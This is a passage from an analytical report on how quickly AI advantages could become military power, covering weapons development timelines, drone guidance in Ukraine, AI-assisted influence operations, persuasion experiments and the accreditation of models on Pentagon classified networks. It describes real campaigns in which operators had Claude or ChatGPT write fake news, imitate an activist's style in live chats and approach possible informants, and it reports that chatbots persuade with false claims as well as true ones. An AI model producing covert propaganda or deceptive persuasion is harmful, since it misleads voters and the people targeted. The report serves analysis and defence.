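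Paperwork caused less of this delay than one might expect. Van Atta and colleagues found that protests by losing bidders, rewritten contracts and similar problems usually added months rather than years, and that developing the underlying technology early enough mattered more. Tate, of the same institute, found that complicated weapons take longer and that programmes fall behind mainly because their original schedules were too optimistic. *An Analysis of Weapon System Acquisition Schedules* (Drezner and Smith, 1990) had already concluded that no single reform would shorten the process. Even if an AI system did all the paperwork instantly, most of the delay for large, complicated weapons would therefore remain.

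Bureaucracy may matter more for simple weapons. The Replicator programme had delivered only hundreds of drones, instead of thousands, by its August 2025 deadline. Two officials involved told Steckler that bureaucratic hurdles were a main reason.

### A ten-year programme

Suppose that a weapon takes ten years to develop and field, and that design and analysis account for 40% of that time, or four years. If AI does this work 20 times faster, the programme takes

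6 + 4/20 = 6.2 years.

By Amdahl's law, that makes the whole programme about 1.6 times faster. Even if design and analysis were instant, six years of physical work would remain. The 40% share for design and analysis is an assumption, but it would have to be more than 80% for a state with a two-year lead to finish this programme before its rival caught up.

The six physical years are not fixed, though, because part of that time goes on prototypes that fail. Suppose that production and fielding take three years, that building and testing each prototype takes one year, and that each prototype has a one-in-three chance of passing its trials. On average the developers need three prototypes, which accounts for the other three years. If better simulation raises the chance to two in three, they need only 1.5 on average, and the programme takes

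3 + 1.5 + 0.2 = 4.7 years.

AI has then more than halved the programme's original ten years, although each prototype still takes as long to build and test. Even if the first prototype passed, the programme would take 4.2 years. To shorten it further, the developers would have to speed up the physical work.

Weapons developers could also build several designs at once. If three different prototypes each had an independent two-in-three chance of passing their tests, at least one would pass 26 times in 27. Fast design makes it easier to find three candidates worth building, but building and testing all three would take three times as much workshop and test-range capacity as one.

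### How much testing simulation can replace

Engineers have used simulation for decades, and Fox and colleagues found that it had proved its value on a variety of aircraft and missile programmes. Yet testing still took about the same share of development costs, because weapons and their test programmes had become more complex. The same could happen with AI if a military used better simulation to attempt a more ambitious weapon rather than to finish the same one sooner.

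Some faults also appear only in a complete weapon under realistic conditions. The Mitchell Institute (2021), an American air power research group, found that some programmes tested too little before the decision to start production and lacked test units that resembled the final product. These programmes discovered problems later, when changes cost more. A simulation can predict such faults only if its makers know enough about how the parts affect one another.

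The Pentagon could do more with the tools it has, such as digital twins, which are computer models that engineers update with data from the real system. GAO found that few programmes had built one that met good practice, and few had tested a complete digital prototype. Of 40 programmes that joined a fast track between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technology, even though the track is meant to take no more than five years. The Army has tried three times in eight years to acquire augmented-reality headgear for soldiers, but GAO reported in June 2026 that it still had no operational version. AI might help officials recognise sooner that a technology isn't ready, but they would also have to be willing to delay the programme.

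### If good ideas become plentiful

Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, writes in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that skilled human intelligence is now the scarcest input at every step of developing a weapon. If AGI made intelligence abundant, he thinks the shortage would shift to laboratories, test ranges, factories and the networks that bring data back from combat.

Lavelle argues that an AI system can propose a new material, but somebody still has to make and measure it in a laboratory to find out how it behaves. Test ranges limit how many designs a country can check. Factories take time to switch from one product to another, and today's robots are too clumsy for much of the work. Designers also need reports from the front. Lavelle's example is the P-51 Mustang, an American fighter of the Second World War that performed poorly at high altitude and had too little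 range. Pilots reported the faults, and engineers gave it a different engine that greatly improved its performance.

Lavelle therefore wants the Pentagon to pay for factories that can change products quickly, more test facilities, and satellite links that carry data home from every vehicle and patrol. He also suggests buying cheaper weapons with shorter lives, so that factories stay busy and designs stay current. These investments would help whichever country reached AGI first, and he warns against relying on always having the best AI.

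His essay is less clear about how fast military innovation would become. He says AGI could shorten it from decades to weeks, but also that better AI doesn't remove the need for physical production. A small change to a drone might take weeks if the factory and the test range were ready, but a new submarine would take much longer.

A recent case supports his advice about simple weapons. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 to produce an attack drone called LUCAS, which was flying in combat less than a year later. SpektreWorks had copied an Iranian design, so most of the original thinking was already done, and the physical work on a simple weapon took months. The six years in the example above are therefore not a minimum for all weapons. The case also shows that a rival may need little time to copy a simple weapon once it has seen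 one.

Building data centres for AI can compete with building weapons. Austin Gray of Blue Water Autonomy, which makes unmanned ships, told Steckler that shipbuilders and data-centre companies want the same engines from manufacturers such as Caterpillar. Data centres use them in generators. A government that raced to AGI by building data centres as fast as possible could therefore slow some of the production it would need to benefit from AGI.

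### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the most detailed reply to arguments like Lavelle's. They think AI will more likely than not produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, beginning soon after it matches human researchers. They argue this could happen even though many experiments are slow and equipment is limited.

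Their starting point is an economic model of research. More research effort brings faster progress, but doubling the effort less than doubles the speed, and discoveries become harder as the easy ones run out. With their figures, making progress ten times faster takes an immediate increase in effort of about 21.5 times. Keeping up that speed then takes 40% more effort every year. Over a decade, the total increase is

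21.5 × 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 620 times.

A more exact calculation gives roughly 1,000 times. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise this to 10,000 to allow for physical limits. They project that AI research effort will grow by a factor of at least ten billion in the decade after it matches human effort, far more than the model requires.

They also explain how so much thinking could make up for scarce equipment. AI researchers could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human labour planning the remaining experiments. Human workers under AI direction, and later robots, could run more experiments in parallel.

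Whether this answers Lavelle depends on how far thinking can replace physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a formula in which it always can, at a declining rate. They give thinking a weight of 0.7, based on the share of research spending that goes on labour, so 10,000 times as much thinking with the same equipment counts as

10,000^0.7 ≈ 630

times as much research effort. In this formula, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. In Amdahl's law, no amount can. Weapons programmes seem to lie somewhere in between, since better analysis can reduce the number of test flights a missile needs but each remaining flight still requires a missile and a range.

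MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that their conclusion is weaker under a model in which researchers eventually run out of tasks they can do at the same time. In that model, even ten million times as many researchers would make progress only about 13 times faster. They say the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear, and even less clear if discoveries also become harder to find.

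MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast progress for technology as a whole, and they expect it to be fastest in fields such as mathematics and computer science and slower where experiments are expensive. The world could therefore see a century of progress on average while fighter aircraft advanced by much less. Building factories would add further delay. They put the usual time to build a high-tech factory or power station at one to three years, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in ten months. They allow that progress might start a few years after research effort begins to grow. If so, a state with a one-year lead could not use that year to gain new weapons, even if it later held a large technological lead.

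*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which more than half of the participating AI researchers saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. AI researchers, however, have no special knowledge of how fast a country can build factories or test missiles. Rendall and colleagues consider the speed of progress very uncertain but, like Mitre, worry that the mere expectation of a shift in power could start a war.

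### AI at American weapons laboratories

Work at the US nuclear weapons laboratories gives an early indication of how much time AI can save. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the laboratories, reported that they used AI, supercomputers and 3D printing to make Aires Tide, a vehicle for flight tests. According to NNSA (2026), this approach was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing. The laboratories dropped the vehicle from 32,000 feet in two successful tests in May 2026.

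These figures come from the agency, which didn't say in its announcement which earlier project it used for comparison. By Amdahl's law, a job can become seven times faster only if the improvements affect at least six sevenths (86%) of the original time. Unless design previously took up nearly all of that time, printing must have contributed much of the saving, so we can infer little from the figure about what AI achieved by itself.

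*This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, a War on the Rocks article by the agency's head, Brandon Williams, gives a somewhat smaller saving. He writes that such vehicles normally cost $1 million to $2 million each and that making them in-house might cut the cost of a flight test tenfold. People chose the final design. He also stresses that Aires Tide is not a weapon, so it didn't need the production and training that follow a weapon's trials.

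Two other details in his article support Lavelle. An industry team spent most of a year getting its AI model to work on a secure computer at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories. Later projects can use the same installation, but a delay that long could use up much of a short lead in AI. The laboratories also depend on the armed forces' crowded schedule of flight tests, and having their own vehicles gives them more choice about when to test. In this case, they used AI partly to ease a shortage of testing.

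General-purpose models also lack some of the knowledge these laboratories need. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported a plan to give about 15,000 scientists access to OpenAI's models. But Sandia researcher Siva Rajamanickam says in Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* that commercial models "often fall short" on questions about the agency's work, because their developers have no access to its data. Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore have therefore built a prototype model trained on data from all three, without exchanging the data. Such private data could make a lead last longer, because a rival that copied the commercial model would not have it.

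Aires Tide came out of the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, puts the programme's budget at $5 billion and reports that the two laboratories will lead 13 projects, in areas such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. Much of the programme has civilian aims, so its total spending is a poor guide to how much AI work goes into weapons.

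### Weapons that improve through software

A military can improve some weapons without building new ones. Electronic-warfare equipment, which detects and jams enemy radar and radio, depends partly on software and stored data. When an enemy uses an unfamiliar radar signal, analysts can study recordings of it and update existing equipment. Most of that work is analysis, so AI could shorten it a great deal. But an update can't make an antenna receive frequencies it wasn't built for or give a transmitter more power. Those changes need new hardware. Van Atta and colleagues expected some programmes, including the US Navy's Next Generation Jammer, to enter service years after the threat appeared.

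Software can also be slow. Tate found that it increasingly affects how long weapons take to develop. An update that changes how a missile flies may need new trials, and crews have to trust the change before they will use it in combat.

The best figures on software-based improvement come from drones in Ukraine. Most small attack drones there depend on a pilot's radio link, which the enemy can jam. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells an AI guidance module for $300 per drone. If the link fails, such guidance can keep a drone heading for a target the pilot has already chosen. According to a March 2025 CSIS report cited by Steckler, AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from about 10–20% to 70–80%. The report also found that precision remained low, so drones that reach their targets don't necessarily destroy them.

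At the middle of each range, the share of drones that arrive rises from 15% to 75%. An army would then need about 1.3 drones for each one that arrives, instead of nearly seven. If a drone costs $700 without the module and $1,000 with it, the cost per arrival falls from about $4,700 to $1,300.

Better guidance can therefore partly substitute for higher production. Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day. If the success rate for all of them rose from 15% to 75%, 6,750 would get through instead of 1,350. At the 15% rate, Ukraine would need 45,000 drones a day to match that. The real gain would be smaller, because many of its drones already have some AI guidance and others do different jobs. But the calculation shows why Lavelle's argument applies less to a weapon that factories already produce in large numbers.

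The module is still a physical product, and the best object-detection models that run on small onboard computers perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions. Every unmanned system in Ukraine still needs at least one human pilot. Ukrainian developers can test changes in combat, which gives them faster feedback than a peacetime military gets from test ranges.

A lead in drone guidance may not last long. Automatic target recognition and final-approach guidance are decades old, and the main change is that they are now cheap enough for small drones. Both Russian and Ukrainian drones have used Nvidia processors, which Russia obtains through unofficial suppliers. Russia can also recover fallen Ukrainian drones and study their guidance systems.

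## Propaganda and influence operations at scale

Influence operations need the least integration of the five candidates. They require no weapon to build or test, and a small team with commercial tools could begin within days.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes propaganda campaigns that needed few resources. One person in Bangladesh used a program that had Claude write fake news, in batches of 15 headlines and three full stories, to help a party that had lost power in 2024. The operator produced at least 1,500 headlines and rotated through 29 accounts to avoid detection. A French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites. Anthropic found no sign that a government directed either campaign, but governments use the same methods. Three Iranian propaganda bodies had Claude write doctrine manuals, campaign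 plans and databases of targets. Anthropic thinks this work would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office.

Adoption therefore uses up almost none of a lead in AI. It is less clear how much a state gains.

### From a message to a state's aim

An influence operation succeeds only if somebody writes a message, the intended audience sees and believes it, and people then change their behaviour in a way that helps the state behind the operation. AI has helped most with the writing. It produces fluent text in languages the operators don't speak and can adapt one story for several audiences.

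*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines a propaganda site with ties to Russia that started using AI to write its articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The extra articles help the operators only if more people read them.

AI helps much less with finding readers. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that distribution is the main challenge, and that operators struggle if they can't get their content in front of people in a way that seems credible. AI can help fake popularity. An Istanbul company used Claude to build a system that ran about a thousand fake accounts aimed at Malaysian voters, and Anthropic saw a request for one million artificial views on the prime minister's account.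 Artificial views don't persuade anyone, though, unless they lead real people to look at the content.

### What the experiments measured

Most of the good evidence on whether AI can persuade people comes from experiments with chatbots. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Extra training after a model's initial development raised its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and better instructions by as much as 27%. Making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the person had less effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Lin and colleagues (2025) found that conversations with a chatbot could shift voters' preferences between candidates.

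*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with skilled people, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how much more each group of human persuaders shifted participants' views than the control conversation did, and how far AI outperformed each group.

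| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of people.

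The AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount of information it supplied. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally well, and participants could seldom tell them apart. A propagandist can therefore lie with little loss of persuasiveness, at least within a single conversation.

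The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted 2,782 participants from the first three experiments after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received a new bonus after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

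### A paid participant and a passing stranger

The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues measure how persuasive an AI is once somebody is talking to it, but not how well it can get that person's attention, which is where most influence operations seem to fail. Everyone in the experiments had agreed to take part and received about £12 an hour, and half of the political conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. Someone scrolling through social media may skip a post or look at it for only a second or two.

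A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose a state's AI sends a private message to one million foreign voters. Of these, 2% reply, and half of those who reply stay for a full conversation. If each point of lasting change in average agreement counts as one person in a hundred switching sides, the number of minds changed is

1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.019 = 190.

Human persuaders holding the same 10,000 conversations would change about 40 minds, based on their measured effect of 0.4 percentage points. The AI changes about 190, almost five times as many, but 99% of the people it wrote to never had the conversation. Doubling the reply rate would change about 190 more minds.

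Reversing an election decided by 10,000 votes would require about 5,000 people to switch, because each switch changes the margin by two votes. With the lasting effect of 1.9 points, that would take about 263,000 conversations and 26 million messages, which the platforms would probably notice. An operation on the eve of the vote could use the immediate effect of 12.9 points, which would reduce the need to about 39,000 conversations and 3.9 million messages. A hundred people would need about 90 hours each to hold that many 14-minute conversations one at a time, while an AI could hold them all in an evening.

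These figures probably overstate what an attacker could achieve. Voters may hold firmer views about a candidate than about a policy they have seldom considered, and a change on a survey scale may not change a vote. But the difference between 263,000 and 39,000 conversations suggests that a state would do better to prepare for a particular day than to try to influence foreign opinion for years.

### Campaigns in the field

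Evidence from real elections suggests that reaching people is hard. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied Americans' exposure to Russian Twitter accounts during the 2016 election by linking survey responses from about 1,500 people to the accounts they followed. One per cent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, which was highest among people who already identified strongly as Republicans. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. They studied one platform before modern chatbots existed, so their results show the difficulty AI has to overcome, but not whether it has done so.

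Fake accounts also struggled to find an audience before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Cyabra, a company that monitors social media, examined about 274,000 posts on four platforms about six election campaigns. According to UA.News' *Fake bots targeted candidates in five U.S. states* (2026), it judged roughly one post in nine to be suspect, but posts by real users got 99.8% of views on X. If one in nine posts on X was suspect too, the average suspect post there got about a sixtieth of the views of a genuine one. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that three China-linked groups of accounts drew attention mostly from within their own circles, and that US intelligence agencies thought foreign efforts were minimal overall. Some operations may still be undiscovered.

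Paying for an audience does not guarantee belief either. Domestic campaigns and groups, mostly Republican, spent more than $187 million on advertisements made with AI. Some showed scenes too absurd to believe, and voters may have seen them as manipulative. The Democrats won easily, as many polls had predicted, though voters had many other reasons for their choice.

AI companies rate the campaigns they find on the Breakout Scale, which runs from One, for content confined to a single community on one platform, to Six. In its first such report, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), OpenAI rated none of five campaigns above Two. Anthropic rated eight of the campaigns in its 2026 report, seven of them at Three or below. The French agency's 8,913 articles received a Two because most attracted little visible interest.

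The exception in Anthropic's report, rated Four, already had an audience through a radio station. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write pro-Russian and anti-French material for Radio Lengo Songo, which investigators say the Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded. The station broadcast the material daily.

In October 2026 OpenAI reported a campaign at Five for the first time. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains how it spread. Russian operatives said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked some schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of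 the European Parliament suggested an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera.

AI had a small part in this success. The operatives used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors, and less often to generate fake material. They also ran a fake research centre in Latin America. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the centre's local employees apparently did their interviews and research without knowing that they worked for a Russian operation. In a separate campaign, Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to real outlets under seven invented names. About a dozen outlets published almost 100 of the articles. OpenAI concluded that campaigns that placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

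Governments may not know how well their own campaigns are doing. The Russian operatives asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for even if they had not been involved. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* adds that internal reports seemed to inflate the campaigns' results through misleading calculations.

The companies' reports probably make influence operations look less effective than they are. Anthropic often catches campaigns while operators are still building them, and it can't track the material once it leaves Claude. Operators who run a downloaded model on their own machines don't appear in the reports. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Anthropic has seen some people it blocked move to open models.

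### GoLaxy

The fullest public account of a more ambitious system comes from the documents of GoLaxy, a Chinese company that an institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded in 2010. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University obtained 399 pages of these documents, which became public in August 2025. According to Lawfare's summary, they describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of pieces of data a day, builds psychological profiles and creates lifelike fake personas. DiMolfetta reports in *Researchers detail new ‘gray zone conflict’ in AI-driven Chinese propaganda* that GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders.

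In an essay reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), Goldstein and Benson argue that earlier operations relied on crude mass messaging and probably had limited impact. They think the greatest danger now is propaganda that goes unnoticed in ordinary online conversation.

The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to do and what it told potential customers, but weak evidence of results. The researchers say GoLaxy ran campaigns against Hong Kong's protests in 2020 and around Taiwan's election in 2024. Taiwan still elected Lai Ching-te, the candidate Beijing liked least, though he might have won by a larger margin without the campaign. Defense One (2025) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control of the company, although the researchers found signs that it worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies.

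GoLaxy employed nearly 1,000 people, according to The Record. One person can flood a website with fake news, but following thousands of foreign politicians and maintaining credible personas for years seems to take a large organisation. A government that hires such a company does not have to build that organisation itself.

### Whether conversation removes the limit

One criticism of the field evidence is that it concerns posts and articles, while AI's real strength is conversation. A person who replies to a message has already given it some attention, and an AI can answer their specific objections. It can also talk to far more people at once than any human team.

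The campaign that came closest to this exploited the trust a real activist had built with his contacts. People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition movement, had Claude read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts and copy his style. They then used Claude to hold live political conversations with those contacts, some of them inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. Anthropic rated the campaign only a Two, but on a scale that measures public spread and would not capture a successful private conversation.

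States sometimes need to persuade only a few people. Anthropic also describes an operator, possibly a contractor for Chinese state security, who knew no Arabic and used Claude to approach people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed groups. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect offering them money for information, and translated the replies. Conversational skill may matter more here than in an election, because one well-placed informant can justify the whole effort.

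Conversation makes contact with the general public more persuasive, but covert operators still have to get past platforms' identity checks and persuade strangers to reply. As more operators try this, people may become warier of messages from strangers. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive. Repeated conversations might also keep the persuasive effect from fading, but nobody has tested this well yet. Even then, success would depend on the state's aim, since Weisiger doubts that any message can make people act against their core interests. Making people distrust the news is a more modest aim and may not require them to believe any particular story.

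A state could influence the chatbots people already consult instead of trying to reach strangers itself. In a survey reported in Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), one in five American voters planned to ask an AI about a race on their ballot, although only 1% considered AI their most credible source of election information. Shortly before the midterms, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from a Russia-linked fake video about James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* argues that such answers give a falsehood more credibility than a social media post could. The episode shows a new way to reach voters but not a successful use of it, since Talarico won.

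Operators with a slightly older model than their rivals' could run much the same influence operations. They can plant false stories for other people's chatbots to find, and the 2025 experiments suggest that training and instructions affect persuasiveness more than model size does. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that when both sides can use the best systems, the companies that build them may gain the most influence, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. A government that controlled a chatbot popular in a rival country would have an audience that already trusted the chatbot, but it would need years to win those users and could lose them quickly if anyone exposed the manipulation.

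## Getting a model onto secret networks

Influence operations can run on rented computers that hold no secrets. Cyber units, intelligence analysts and military planners work with classified material, so a model helps them most on classified networks. In the United States, getting a model onto those networks requires approvals, contracts and security checks, though no new factory or way of fighting. These steps take time, which shortens any lead in AI.

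### What a model has to pass

A system needs a formal approval, called an authorization to operate, before it may run on an official US network. Its developers document how it protects data, assessors test it, and a senior official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Another office that wants the same software may repeat much of this work unless it accepts the first office's approval.

An approval covers data only up to a certain sensitivity. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by impact level. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) explains that level 5 is the highest for sensitive data that isn't classified. Level 6 covers secret data. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes "level 7" as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

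People cleared to a given level still can't see everything at that level. Special access programmes, for instance, restrict some secrets to people who need them for a particular task. A model that serves several such groups must not include one group's material in its answers to another.

According to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026), the Pentagon's unclassified network, NIPRNet, connects to the internet, while SIPRNet, for classified information, and JWICS, for top-secret material, are air-gapped. A company therefore can't update a model on JWICS over the internet. Someone has to check each new version and carry it across.

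The company also has to accept the government's contract terms. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, ordered officials in its AI strategy of 9 January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (Department of War, 2026). According to Defense One (2026), a use of AI then has to meet only the legal standard the department applies to force in general.

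### A 30-day target

The strategy also directs the Pentagon's AI office to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. It lists authorizations to operate among the "blockers" to remove and calls for offices to accept one another's approvals quickly. Officials who refuse the AI office's requests for data must justify the refusal within seven days. The strategy gives no figure for how long an authorization takes, so the best evidence comes from individual projects.

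Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, describe an older programme to help military command centres process large amounts of data. It took 18 months to produce a basic working version and six more to deploy it worldwide. Plumb used to run the AI office, which led the programme, and she and Horowitz present this as a success. Such software is more complicated to install than a chatbot because it has to connect many existing systems.

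The main steps since then show how much the Pentagon has sped up, and where it still waits.

| Date | Step | Networks or data |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Anthropic signs a contract worth up to $200 million | Includes classified networks |
| December 2025 | GenAI.mil, a chatbot platform for the whole department, opens with Google's Gemini | Sensitive but unclassified |
| 9 January 2026 | The AI strategy sets the 30-day target | All levels |
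| Early February | OpenAI agrees to add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil | Sensitive but unclassified |
| 27 February to 3 March | The Pentagon names Anthropic a supply-chain risk | All levels |
| April | Army Cyber Command sets up a task force to build AI agents | The Army's own network |
| 1 May | Eight companies agree to provide AI | Levels 6 and 7 |
| After April | Cyber Command and the NSA set up a joint task force | The most secret networks |
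| 31 August | ChatGPT and xAI's Grok join GenAI.mil | Level 5 |
| 5 October | The Pentagon orders a trial of AI for deciding what is secret | Classification decisions |
| 12 October | The Army says its AI agents have worked on its live network | The Army's own network |

The clearest measurement of how long deployment takes comes from ChatGPT, which needed nearly seven months from agreement to launch on GenAI.mil, a network that holds nothing classified. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) dates the agreement to early February. In June, OpenAI expected to be ready within weeks, according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). ChatGPT launched there on 31 August, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) calls months of security testing.

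A state with a six-month lead would have about five months to use it if a model reached secret networks in 30 days, and none if the model took as long as ChatGPT did. But ChatGPT was new to the platform, and the 30-day target is mainly for updates, so the next version of ChatGPT will be a better test of the target.

The May agreements are harder to judge. In its announcement, the War Department says that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle will deploy their AI at levels 6 and 7. On the same day, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still finalising the details. The department did not say when users would have the models.

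### What users get once a model arrives

More than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil in its first five months, according to the War Department. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) puts the number at almost 1.7 million by July. That is unusually fast adoption for the Pentagon, but the department counted only "tens of millions" of prompts in those first five months. If that means 50 million, the average user sent about 38, or fewer than two a week. Some had only just joined and others probably used it daily, but the average suggests most users had not changed how they worked.

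The secure version may also do less than the commercial one. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an anonymous official who pays for Claude at home and does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil, the official could not connect other software to the model, build agents or use the model inside an email inbox. The War Department says users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform by May, so it and the official may mean different things by "agent". If the official's experience is common, the 30-day target is the wrong measure, because a new model can arrive on time without the features that make it useful.

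Small teams that build their own tools seem to do better. Captain Ryan Hetrick leads a Pentagon task force that works alongside military units. He said in November that an agent his team built with the 101st Airborne Division had cut the time for one cyber task from 100 hours to 15, though this figure is his own. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that the team built the agent in a tent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky.

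### Use before public release

The fastest known case suggests that an intelligence agency can have a model before the public does. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Breaking Defense reported that the NSA was using it by 1 May, less than a month later, even though the Pentagon had barred Anthropic's products in March. The model was not yet publicly available.

This report about a secretive agency leaves open whether the NSA ran the model on a classified network or only tested it elsewhere. General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command, created a joint task force to assess how such models could run safely on the most secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which relays a report by Politico. This suggests that routine use on those networks had not yet begun. The NSA's AI Security Center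 provides most of the technical expertise, and a Cyber Command officer leads the work.

Models that find software flaws faster than the best human hackers prompted the task force. Anthropic estimated that comparable tools could be widely available in six to 24 months. If the six-month estimate is right and deployment on the most secret networks takes as long as GenAI.mil did, other states will have such tools before Cyber Command can use them there. If the 24-month estimate is right, Cyber Command will have a lead of well over a year.

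Army Cyber Command also moved quickly with a small unit, Task Force Lexington, which it set up in April with nearly a dozen soldiers and civilians under a colonel. The team builds agents for specific jobs, such as network analyst or data engineer, and trains them in a sandbox, a closed copy of a network where mistakes do no harm. By 12 October, about six months after the unit was founded, agents had also worked live in the Army's part of the Pentagon's network. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, quotes the command's leader, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, as saying that it treats each agent like a human beginner. People check the agent's work and retrain it before it moves on to the next task.

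Eubank said none of the agents had so far strayed. Most of the roles he described are for defending the Army's own network, where the command can see what an agent does and undo it. An agent inside a foreign network would be harder to supervise, so an attacking unit might need longer.

Both commands have strong reasons to hurry. In testimony to the House Armed Services Committee in April, Sutton (2026) urged the Pentagon to adopt frontier AI for cyber operations "at speed", and cited a Google report that hostile groups were using its Gemini model at every stage of their operations. Vincent (2026) reports in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* that the Pentagon is also 24,000 people short in a cyber workforce of about 240,000, and will now require all of its cybersecurity staff to train in AI.

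### The dispute with Anthropic

A vendor's refusal can also keep a model off a network. Claude was one of the few language models approved for the Pentagon's classified networks, which it reached through a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services. According to Fortune (2026), those two companies already ran the secure software and cloud services the model needed. A new vendor can likewise save time by using a platform that has already passed the checks.

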